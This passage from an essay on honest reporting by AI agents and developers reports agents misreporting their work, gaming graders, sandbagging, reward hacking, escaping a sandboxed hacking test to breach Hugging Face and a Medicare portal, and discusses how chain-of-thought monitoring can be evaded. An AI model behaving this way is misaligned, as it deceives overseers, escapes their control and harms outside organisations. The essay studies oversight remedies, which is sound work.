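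There is less evidence from real use. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. Inaccurate reports by the agents about their own work made up 22.6% of the cases of misbehaviour. The problem therefore occurs outside the laboratory, but this figure doesn't measure what share of sessions include it.

### Teams of agents

A person who gives a large task to an AI system may now be dealing with a hierarchy. A managing model divides the work among other agents, called *subagents*, and summarises what they return. The person might read a one-page summary from the managing model, which may never have seen the files the subagents worked from.

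Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the economics of superiors and subordinates also applies when one AI model manages others. Each subagent sees text that the managing model does not, and the managing model usually can't see how a subagent reached its answer. If a subagent also has a goal that conflicts with the task, it has a reason to distort its report. This gap in information is part of how such systems work, but the evidence for conflicting goals comes from experiments with single models in contrived situations, such as a threat to replace them. The paper does not measure how often subagents mislead a managing model.

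Information can also be lost when no goals conflict, as when people summarise one another's summaries. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a theoretical trade-off. An agent that starts from another's summary may fail more often than one that has all the earlier work, but a model also makes more mistakes as its input grows. Dividing a task among agents helps only if the longer input would cause more failures than the summaries do.

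*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) measured how much knowledge is lost when AI agents pass notes to their successors. The agents had to work out the hidden rules of an artificial world, and the researchers checked each statement in the notes against the true rules. Agents running on all six models lost knowledge. Most of the loss came from summarising earlier summaries, and it disappeared when each agent wrote its summary from the original record.

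Warnings can weaken in the same way. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested what happens to a firm restriction, such as a requirement to stop until someone gives approval, when one agent hands work to another. The researchers shortened the message, placed a deadline before the restriction, or mentioned a similar case in which someone had made an exception. They recorded which parts of the restriction disappeared or weakened, and whether the next agent did what it forbade. If a summary changes "stop" to "note that approval is pending", the person at the end of the chain may never learn that the work should have stopped.

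There are fewer measurements of false claims by subagents. Smyth and colleagues ran 1,200 more reviews in which they either required six of the models to delegate or forbade it. Delegation led agents to cover more of the files, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading. Smyth and colleagues also note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them, but this acknowledgment does not include an estimate of how often that happens.

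*ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 managing models the same set of subagents and tasks they could not finish alone. The best model completed 74.4% of the tasks. The test scores the final answer and how well the managing model assigned work and permissions. It does not distinguish a managing model that believed a false report from one that misunderstood a true one, so it does not provide an estimate of how often false reports mislead managing models.

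The number of subagents could matter a great deal. Suppose the managing model divides the 6,250 pages among ten subagents, and each has a 5% chance of falsely claiming to have read its whole share. If these errors are independent and the managing model checks nothing, 40% of its monthly reports to the director will rely on at least one false claim. The true figure depends on how often a managing model catches such claims, which none of these studies measured.

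## Getting honest reports from AI systems

Pilots report more of their mistakes when they can't lose their licence for it, and surprise re-measurements helped make Gujarat's auditors more honest. Developers have tried versions of both remedies on AI models. They have also used one model to review another's work, much as a firm hires an auditor.

### Rewarding a confession separately

An agent that fails a task and admits it usually scores lower in training than one that successfully hides the failure. A developer could score admitted failure as highly as success, but the agent would then gain nothing by attempting a hard task. The firm in Prendergast's model faces the same tradeoff between effort and honesty.

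OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this choice. After the model answers, it is prompted for a *confession*, which lists every instruction the answer should have followed, assesses whether it did, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and training applies that score only to the confession. Admitting to cheating therefore can't lower the answer's score.

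OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, fabrication and disobedience. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. The definition implies that this is a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If so, and if the model broke its instructions in half of all cases, it failed to confess about 9% of its violations.

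In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, regardless of its actual length, which could fool a grader that was bad at counting. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why a model might confess even when it could fool the grader. Suppose it has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so tricking them earns more reward on average. A false denial in the confession might also succeed half the time. But if the model can point to the line of code that tricks the tests, the grader might accept an honest confession 90% of the time. Confessing honestly would then earn more reward on average than denying it.

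OpenAI tested this idea by training a model on tasks with word limits and using the same weak model to grade both its answers and its confessions. As training went on, the grader became worse at spotting violations in the answers, because the trained model had learned to fool it. But the confessions became more accurate, until the trained model confessed to nearly 100% of its violations.

The argument is weaker for faults that the grader can't recognise. An admission narrows where the grader has to look, but to test a claim that everything is in order, it must check the whole answer, which it couldn't do in the first place. If the grader never catches a certain kind of false denial, denying that fault scores as well as admitting it, so training gives the model no incentive to admit it.

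According to OpenAI, most missed confessions came from real confusion, such as when instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake. Confessions may therefore help little when an agent has lost track of which files it opened. Barak and colleagues later tested an improved version of the training, which made the model more likely to list a violation as a failure instead of saying it was unsure. But results seemed to get worse on a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly, in which the prompt warned that a model scoring above 50% would not be deployed. The model often admitted to giving wrong answers without saying why.

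*Split Personality Training* (2026) cites work in which models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also admitted hidden goals more often in adversarial tests. Its own method trains the honest reporter as a small set of extra weights, which the developer switches off while the model does its main task, so training the reporter can't change how the model does that task. In OpenAI's method, the same weights produce the answer and the confession, so training for honesty could in theory make the answers worse. OpenAI calls its result a proof of concept because it used relatively little data and computing power.

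Confessions go further than the immunity that pilots get, because a model that confesses to cheating keeps its full reward for cheating. An employer could not offer a thief the same terms, since he would steal again to keep the money and collect the reward for confessing. Training can avoid encouraging cheating in this way by applying the reward for confessing only to the confession. But the original reward for cheating remains, so confessions reveal cheating without reducing it. The developer can use confessions to find and repair tasks that reward cheating, but lowering an answer's score after the model confesses would give it a reason to stop confessing.

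### Keeping written reasoning out of the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a *chain of thought*. It can reveal what a final report leaves out, much as the engineer's private notebook might record his worries about the foundations. If the director starts using the notebook to decide the engineer's bonus, the engineer will write more cheerful entries. A chain of thought may likewise become less revealing if developers use it to decide how to reward the model.

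In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any developer continues a reward-based frontier training run. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one of its guidelines is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

Suppose a model writes "I will copy the expected answers into the code", then does so, and a grader that reads this sentence gives it a low score. The model can avoid the low score next time by solving the task properly or by copying the answers without saying so. If the task is hard, leaving out the sentence is much easier, so training may remove the sentence without stopping the cheating. A grader that sees only the code can still penalise any copying it detects there, and hiding the reasoning doesn't improve the model's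 score.

Developers have found this rule hard to keep. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during part of their training, although company policy forbade it. A new automated system found the error. OpenAI saw no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for detecting misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

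The AI safety organisation Redwood Research examined the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* and mostly agreed. Its main doubt was about rare statements. A grader had seen the reasoning in 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's training attempts. If the model had mentioned a dangerous goal in one in a thousand of these and received a lower score each time, only 15 attempts in a million would have been affected. Training is so extensive that this might still have taught the model to stop mentioning the goal, without changing OpenAI's general measure of the model's reasoning. Redwood considered this plausible but unlikely, at perhaps 3%.

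Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward during the training of Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a smaller number during Opus 4.6's training.

Written reasoning may become less useful even if every developer keeps to the rule. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable, partly because they can do more without writing it down. Confessions might stay useful for longer, since OpenAI found that they still worked when the model answered without written reasoning. But in many of the tests by Barak and colleagues, a monitor that read the confession did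 worse than one that read the reasoning. A confession also covers only the kinds of fault the developer thought to ask about.

### Checking the work at random

The director can also leave the agent's honesty alone and check its work. If a share f of its reports is false and a check always recognises a false report, n random checks find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 5% of reports are false, checking 45 reports gives a 0.90 probability of catching at least one false one. The table shows how many checks are needed for the same probability at other rates, and the effect of catching only half of the false reports checked.

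| Share of reports that are false | Checks needed if a check recognises all false reports | Checks needed if it recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 22 |
| 5% | 45 | 91 |
| 1% | 230 | 460 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 4,605 |

These numbers hardly depend on how many reports the agent writes, provided it writes many more than she checks, so random checks take little work even for an agent that produces 50,000 reports a year. They are much better at revealing a problem than at removing it. If the agent writes one report on each of the 625 field offices and 5% are false, 45 checks will find about two of the 31 false reports and leave 29 in her files. If the 45 checks find no false reports, she can say with 90% confidence that no more than 5% are false.

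The checks also have to avoid flagging honest reports as dishonest. If a checker wrongly flags 2% of them, 45 checks of a perfectly honest agent will produce at least one false alarm 60% of the time, so someone has to look at each alarm more closely.

Some claims are easy to check because the work leaves a definite trace. The director can compare an agent's claim to have read every file with the record of the files it opened, run its code on new inputs, or send a surveyor to measure the ground. The agent must not be able to change the record. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of agents' actions where nobody can alter them afterwards. Even a perfect record shows only that the agent opened a file, and the agent may still have ignored a warning in it.

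Somebody has to read the original pages to find out whether a summary left out the most important warning, so each check takes nearly as much effort as redoing the work. Checking a recommendation to reorganise a division can produce only a second opinion. If the checker marks every disagreement as an error and the developer trains the agent on the results, it will learn to guess the checker's opinion, as Prendergast's yes man guesses his boss's.

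### Teams of rivals

An AI reviewer can check far more work than a person can. In *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Vijayaraghavan, Jayachandran and colleagues describe a financial analysis system built by their company, Isotopes AI. A planning agent lists the steps and what a successful result must contain. Once the user has approved the plan, other agents write and run the code. Critic agents then check the result against the listed criteria, and any critic can send it back. The agents that wrote the code can't declare it finished, and the critics run on models from a different provider.

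In 522 sessions with customers, the critics accepted the first attempt in 130 and demanded changes in 392. Users rejected the final result in 41 sessions, or 7.9%. The company counts the other 92.1% as successes, but users can reject only the errors they notice. A convincing false report would count as a success, so 7.9% may understate how often the final results were wrong. The researchers also could not measure how often critics rejected good work, so some of the 392 first attempts may have been right. Repeated attempts accounted for 38.6% of the cost of those sessions.

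A smaller test with a known answer involved finding the $40 difference between nine invoices and a company's expense records. A single model found the right difference in 6 of 10 attempts and sounded confident in all ten. The team found it in 18 of 20. If the two were equally accurate, a gap at least this large in the team's favour would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The team took 4.2 minutes, compared with one or two for the single model, and could try again after a rejection, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from having separate critics.

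The researchers also asked the single model to check its own work in five trials where it had found the right answer, and in three it switched to a wrong one. They conclude that self-checking reduces accuracy, but they tested it only on right answers, which it could not improve. The results don't show how often the model would have corrected a wrong answer.

A separate reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the others. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of false reports. If their misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss only 4%. But if 10% of false reports fool every reviewer and only the remaining misses are independent, two reviewers will both miss about 11%, and even a hundred reviewers would all miss 10%.

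The final critic in the Isotopes system caught only 7 of the 48 faulty sessions that earlier critics had let through. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues think the remaining errors depended on things no critic could know, such as what the user had meant, but errors that fool all the critics would produce the same pattern. The researchers also cite a test by Naik on 78 difficult cases, in which accuracy among accepted answers rose from 73.1% with one model to 93.9% with two and 95.6% with three. If the third model had helped as much as the second, the figure would have been about 99%.

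A reviewer might also be lenient towards work by its own model, either because it reasons the same way or because it prefers writing like its own. Isotopes took the sensible precaution of using critics from another provider, but it did not compare them with critics from the same provider, so its results don't measure how much this helped. A direct test would give the same false reports to a copy of the model that wrote them and to an equally capable model from another developer, without telling either who wrote them. In the meantime, the director has reason to use different models, because two copies of one model can overlook the same fault without colluding, whereas a human supervisor needs a reward to hide a worker's faults.

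### When approval replaces checking

People who receive approved work may assume that someone has checked it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that this happens when AI agents write software faster than people can review it. An agent's work often counts as complete when the agent has written a completion marker, left no tasks open and repeated that it is finished, though none of this shows that the code works. In a worse case, the next program searches the agent's report for the words "tests: pass" and treats them as proof that the tests ran.

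Automated tests that run are better evidence, but passing them doesn't show that the tests are sufficient or that the program does what the customer wanted.

A person usually has to approve an AI agent's change before it takes effect. If he has eight hours for 20 changes, he can spend 24 minutes on each. If agents send him 200, he has less than two and a half minutes for each, and will probably check only whether the tests passed. The company's records show the same approval in both cases. Romanchuk and Bondar define a *responsibility vacuum* as a decision that nobody has both the authority to approve and the ability to understand.

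The paper also argues that adding more automated tests makes the problem worse, because a reviewer with more test results to read will spend less time on the code. This claim needs evidence, but the paper is conceptual and offers none. A new test might catch more errors than a hurried reviewer would have found. The paper's claim about responsibility is stronger, since a test can't be held responsible for a decision that nobody understood.

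One proposed remedy is to make someone responsible for a whole batch of changes instead of each one. Random checks suit this well. A reviewer could examine 20 of 200 changes for 24 minutes each and hold back the batch if he finds a serious fault. He would learn much more about the batch than by glancing at every change, but he might miss a single disastrous one, so changes that could do great harm still need individual review.

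### Where the comparison with employees fails

An AI agent has no promotion to lose, and the company can study it in ways it can't study an engineer. To record everything an engineer did, the company would have to follow him around all day, and it still couldn't find out what he would have reported about the same site if nobody had promised him a bonus. It can give an agent the same task a hundred times with the promise of a bonus and a hundred times without. The comparison is informative only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary work, and OpenAI's guidelines recommend tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested.

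If the director finds that one engineer lied, she learns little about the other 624. If 625 copies of one model write the reports, a false report by one is evidence about them all, and correcting the model corrects every copy. But the copies' honest mistakes don't cancel out as the engineers' do, because a model that misreads a certain kind of gauge will misread it at every site.

Random checks also work differently on AI agents than on people. An engineer who hears that a colleague was caught misreporting may report more carefully next month, but an agent that keeps no memory of earlier tasks will not change unless the developer trains it on the results or someone puts a warning in its instructions.

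Training on results is powerful, but it rewards whatever passes the check. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there.

Something similar can happen to reports of failed tasks. The invented figures below use Shapira and colleagues' formula for how training changes a model's responses, with the training strength, β, set to 5.

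| Report on a failed task | Score | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits the failure | 0.3 | 80% | 37% |
| False claim that the check catches | 0 | 16% | 2% |
| False claim that the check misses | 1 | 4% | 61% |

The total share of false claims would rise from 20% to 63%, but the check would show a great improvement because detected false claims would fall from 16% to 2%. Unlike an engineer, a trained model doesn't need to work out which lies the surveyor can't detect, or hear it from a colleague.

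If an admission also scored 1, the false claims that the check misses would rise only from 4% to 5%. That is one reason to reward candour separately, as confession training does. The developer can also keep some checks out of training and use them only to measure the model's honesty. Those checks lose some of their value each time the developer trains several versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on them.

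## How AI developers report to boards, regulators and the public

When an AI model does something it shouldn't, the first person to know is usually an engineer at the company that built it. The engineer tells a manager, who decides whether the problem is worth the executives' time. The executives decide what to tell the board, and the company decides what to tell regulators and the public. An official at the end of this chain is in much the same position as the director of the waterworks company, but often can't order anyone to send a report.

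People at every step have reasons to soften the news. An engineer who stops a test holds up colleagues who need the results. His manager may have promised a release date, and the executives have investors and customers to reassure. A minister whose department ran a hacked website would like the damage to be small. These motives are inferred from people's positions and don't show that anyone softened a report. The consequences of bad news are better documented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, OpenAI paused some of its work and delayed the release of its next model, and Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena.

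A report can be late without being distorted. A company that announces a fault after two months may not have known about it sooner, or it may have been checking the facts or waiting for a better moment. Outsiders can't tell which from the date of the announcement, so they need internal records of who knew what, and when. Two incidents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 have produced more of these records than usual.

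### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability that was supposed to keep them off the internet. OpenAI later published a technical report on the attack that includes the warnings its staff had seen.

In late May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using a store of software packages as a message board and that agents were reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents in the test were also using the message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. A week later, the store broke down under the load, and responders discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline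 on 5 July and blocked the weaknesses they knew about. The company resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents got out again the next day and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

According to OpenAI, when the store broke down, the leaders responsible for incident detection and response did not know about the message board or see why the agents' communication mattered. Responders had identified the board more than a week earlier, so the information had not reached leaders even within the part of the company that handles incidents.

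Nobody has published evidence that the responders hid anything. They may honestly have taken an alarm about an attack as a sign that the test was working, since an agent in a hacking test is supposed to attack things. The on-call staff may also have hesitated to interrupt an expensive test. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led to a faster response, which is believable because the admission is embarrassing. It is less clear that the leaders were as poorly informed as the company's account suggests, because that account clears them of ignoring a warning. NASA's senior managers also told the Challenger commission that they had known nothing about the faulty seals.

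OpenAI disclosed the attack quickly once it understood what had happened. It noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on the 20th and told the public on the 21st. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) adds that OpenAI found out it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. The delay of about a week after the attack therefore seems to have come from slow detection rather than concealment.

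### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI also asked two independent organisations to investigate: METR, which tests AI models, and Redwood Research. Their findings appeared on the same day as OpenAI's report. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

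OpenAI set the investigation's dates, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed or coordinated their actions, but not what OpenAI's staff knew or whom they told. The agreement also excluded the message boards in May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the narrow dates, but the choice of questions matters more for understanding how information passed between people at OpenAI. Because no question covered the staff, OpenAI's report is still the main account of why nobody stopped the test, even though the alarm of 27 June fell within the dates.

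The longer text from METR (2026) shows how much the investigators depended on what OpenAI handed over. OpenAI first gave them about 285 records of agents' work, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They asked for more and eventually had about 1,300. To check whether many were still missing, they chose 100 random messages from the message board and searched their records for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that their records covered the agents behind well over 95% of the activity.

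This was a good check, although OpenAI had supplied the copy of the message board as well. The original plan was for two days on site, but the investigators substantially revised their report after each further visit. If they had left after two days, they would have published a poorer account in good faith. They also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records, and those agents made mistakes that took time to notice.

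OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report except the general terms of their work. In return, the investigators could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without agreeing with them on how to describe the gap. They reported no such removal. This is a useful safeguard against omission, because readers who know about a gap can at least ask about it. But OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

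A reader commenting on a copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. He wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that legislators require this after severe incidents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR also wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the right to run the models involved and study their training data. In this case the investigators could not run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away after the attack.

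Developers have a reasonable argument for some secrecy. Records of a successful attack can teach others how to repeat it, and may name companies that have not yet repaired the damage. The investigators themselves left out the names of some affected services. These risks justify withholding technical details from the public, but not from an investigator who has promised to protect them. They also don't justify excluding the question of which manager heard about the alarm.

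### The Medicare portal

The second incident began before the first, but OpenAI discovered it later. An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when it reached a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The site blocked its access to some information, so the agent broke in. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

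In November the government published almost 100 pages of emails and text messages after a senator requested them. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
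| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and closes the portal | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 93 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |

OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach for most of the first 55 days. It found it by searching back through billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could not have played down the breach before noticing it, though people can fairly blame it for not looking earlier.

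The next 29 days are harder to judge. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, gave the same reason at the hearing on 6 October. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) quotes him as saying that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to inform people early, even with partial information.

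Kwon's explanation may be true, but it comes from the company, and outsiders can't compare it with what OpenAI's staff wrote to one another in August because the published emails are the government's. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Kwon agreed at the hearing that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not sent the email. This counts against deliberate concealment, since a company determined to hide the breach could have stayed silent. But OpenAI was already under scrutiny for the Hugging Face attack, and a breach that leaked later would have harmed the company more.

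HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's copy of a news story, states that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in early September, about a week before the email arrived. OpenAI's security team had already recorded the breach. Either Altman knew about the breach and withheld it, or the news had not reached him after three weeks inside the company. Nothing published so far settles which is right.

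The email was candid about the facts. OpenAI's security team wrote that a model had found a way to make the server carry out its instructions, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. But they described the subject as a "security vulnerability" and sent the message to an address where members of the public report weaknesses in government websites. Someone could read the whole email and think it was a routine tip. The team may have wanted to play the incident down, or they may just have written the kind of email that security researchers regularly write.

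### How the news travelled through the Australian government

Services Australia found the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff took until 15 September to confirm the weakness and rated the impact as low. The head of cybersecurity briefed the minister's advisers two days later. A written submission on 18 September also called the breach low impact and advised that it had no regulatory implications, but warned of media interest. The prime minister's office learned of the breach the next day, nine days after OpenAI's email.

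The low rating was defensible, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later called the direct effects minor. But the rating measured damage to one old portal, while he was at least as interested in the fact that an AI agent had broken into a government website without anyone telling it to. Each summary could be accurate about the damage and leave out why the news mattered.

Officials also thought about how their own conduct would look. On 19 September one of the minister's staff asked whether anyone had told Australia's AI Safety Institute, because "we will get asked when they were advised". The head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without the government's agreement. The plan may have been ordinary caution during an investigation, but it meant that people who had been slow to pass on the news wanted a say in when the public heard it.

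Albanese commissioned a rapid review, and on 10 November the government accepted all 18 of its recommendations but did not release its findings. Albanese suggested that this was for national security reasons. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia among the agencies that took part, so the agency that had missed the email for a day and a half helped review the response. In Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Marles says the report makes clear that the country has "really good cybersecurity protections". He may be right, but Australians can't check his summary against the report.

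### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The review recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. The government plans a regulator that could fine companies for failing to notify it quickly, under legislation due in 2027. Until then, companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. OpenAI and Anthropic have both told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to report. Kwon argues that a legal duty would set clear expectations, whereas OpenAI had been trying to invent its own standard.

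New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of establishing that they occurred. If a rule like this had covered the Medicare breach, and OpenAI had established the facts on 12 August, the government would have heard by 15 August instead of 10 September. The rule would not have shortened the 55 days before 12 August. A developer could also delay its report by taking longer to establish the facts, and OpenAI said its own delay was due to the time it needed to do this.

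A reporting deadline can even discourage a company from looking for incidents, because a company that searches less has fewer to report and also saves money. OpenAI said in the autumn that it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for misbehaviour by its agents, and it has notified over 100 organisations. Anthropic told the hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. That is reassuring if the review was thorough, but no outsider has repeated it.

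Australia expects to give companies some protection from penalties if they report in time, as American aviation does for pilots who admit mistakes. This encourages companies to report incidents they have already found. To make them search for incidents as well, the regulator would have to penalise them for missing what a reasonable search would have found. OpenAI has since started monitoring its agents in real time during training, and Kwon said this had allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

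### Staff who go over their managers' heads

An engineer who thought the alarm of 27 June deserved more attention could have taken it to someone outside his chain of managers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects AI developers' employees who do this if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may go to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share what it receives with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, which gives the board information that the engineer's managers did not write.

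A quarterly report would have been too slow, because the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks after the alarm. The law's protection also covers only violations of the law itself and dangers that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Nobody would have expected harm on that scale from a look at aggregate health statistics. An employee who reported the Medicare breach might have had to rely on more general whistleblower laws, and to judge for themselves whether anyone had broken a law.

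European protection is broader in some ways. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors as well as employees, and lets both report directly to a public authority. But it applies to breaches of the law, so a worker who reports a danger that no law prohibits may not be protected.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would fill part of this gap by protecting people who report a failure to respond to a substantial danger, even if the failure was legal. It was still a bill in December 2026. None of these measures makes anyone act on a warning, and employees who exposed large frauds in other industries often lost their jobs anyway.

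### Auditors, embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of AI developers from 2028, so the audits could not have produced any evidence by the end of 2026. If developers choose and pay their auditors, as companies do in most audit markets, the auditors will have the same reason to please their clients as the old factory auditors in Gujarat had. A registry of auditors, the subject of California's AB 1405, could make it easier to see who is doing this work, but it would not make auditors independent of the clients who pay them.

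Australia intends to have its AI Safety Institute carry out independent assessments, and to penalise developers that refuse them. The government would then choose the assessors, and a regulator could act on their findings. Much will depend on whether the assessors can see internal records or only the finished model. There may also be too few people able to do the job. The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked of the government's plans, "Where are those people in the plan?"

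In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators already working inside OpenAI on 27 June could have asked why the test was continuing. METR and Redwood did not reach their agreement to investigate until more than two weeks after the attack had ended. The promises are voluntary, so their value depends on terms that each developer can set. A developer could let evaluators see every alarm and publish their conclusions, or it could show them a selection and require them to keep quiet. Evaluators who stay for years may also come to side with the people they work with, as Tirole expected of supervisors.

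President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord on 29 September. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. If the auditor reported to that committee, and only the committee could dismiss the auditor, directors could check what executives told them. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A company that dropped its auditor would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger.

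The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits for Congress, has run a check that AI developers neither chose nor paid for. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT in the spring. They got past each one's safeguards in under 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack. GAO agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few tests to compare the four.

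GAO reported to Congress and the public, but it withheld the methods that had worked. The agency can't order a company to change its product. Maggie Hassan, the senator who had requested the tests, said the committee she was about to chair would hold an early hearing on AI risks to homeland security. Covert tests like these cover only what a customer can access, so they would not have revealed an agent breaking out of an internal test.
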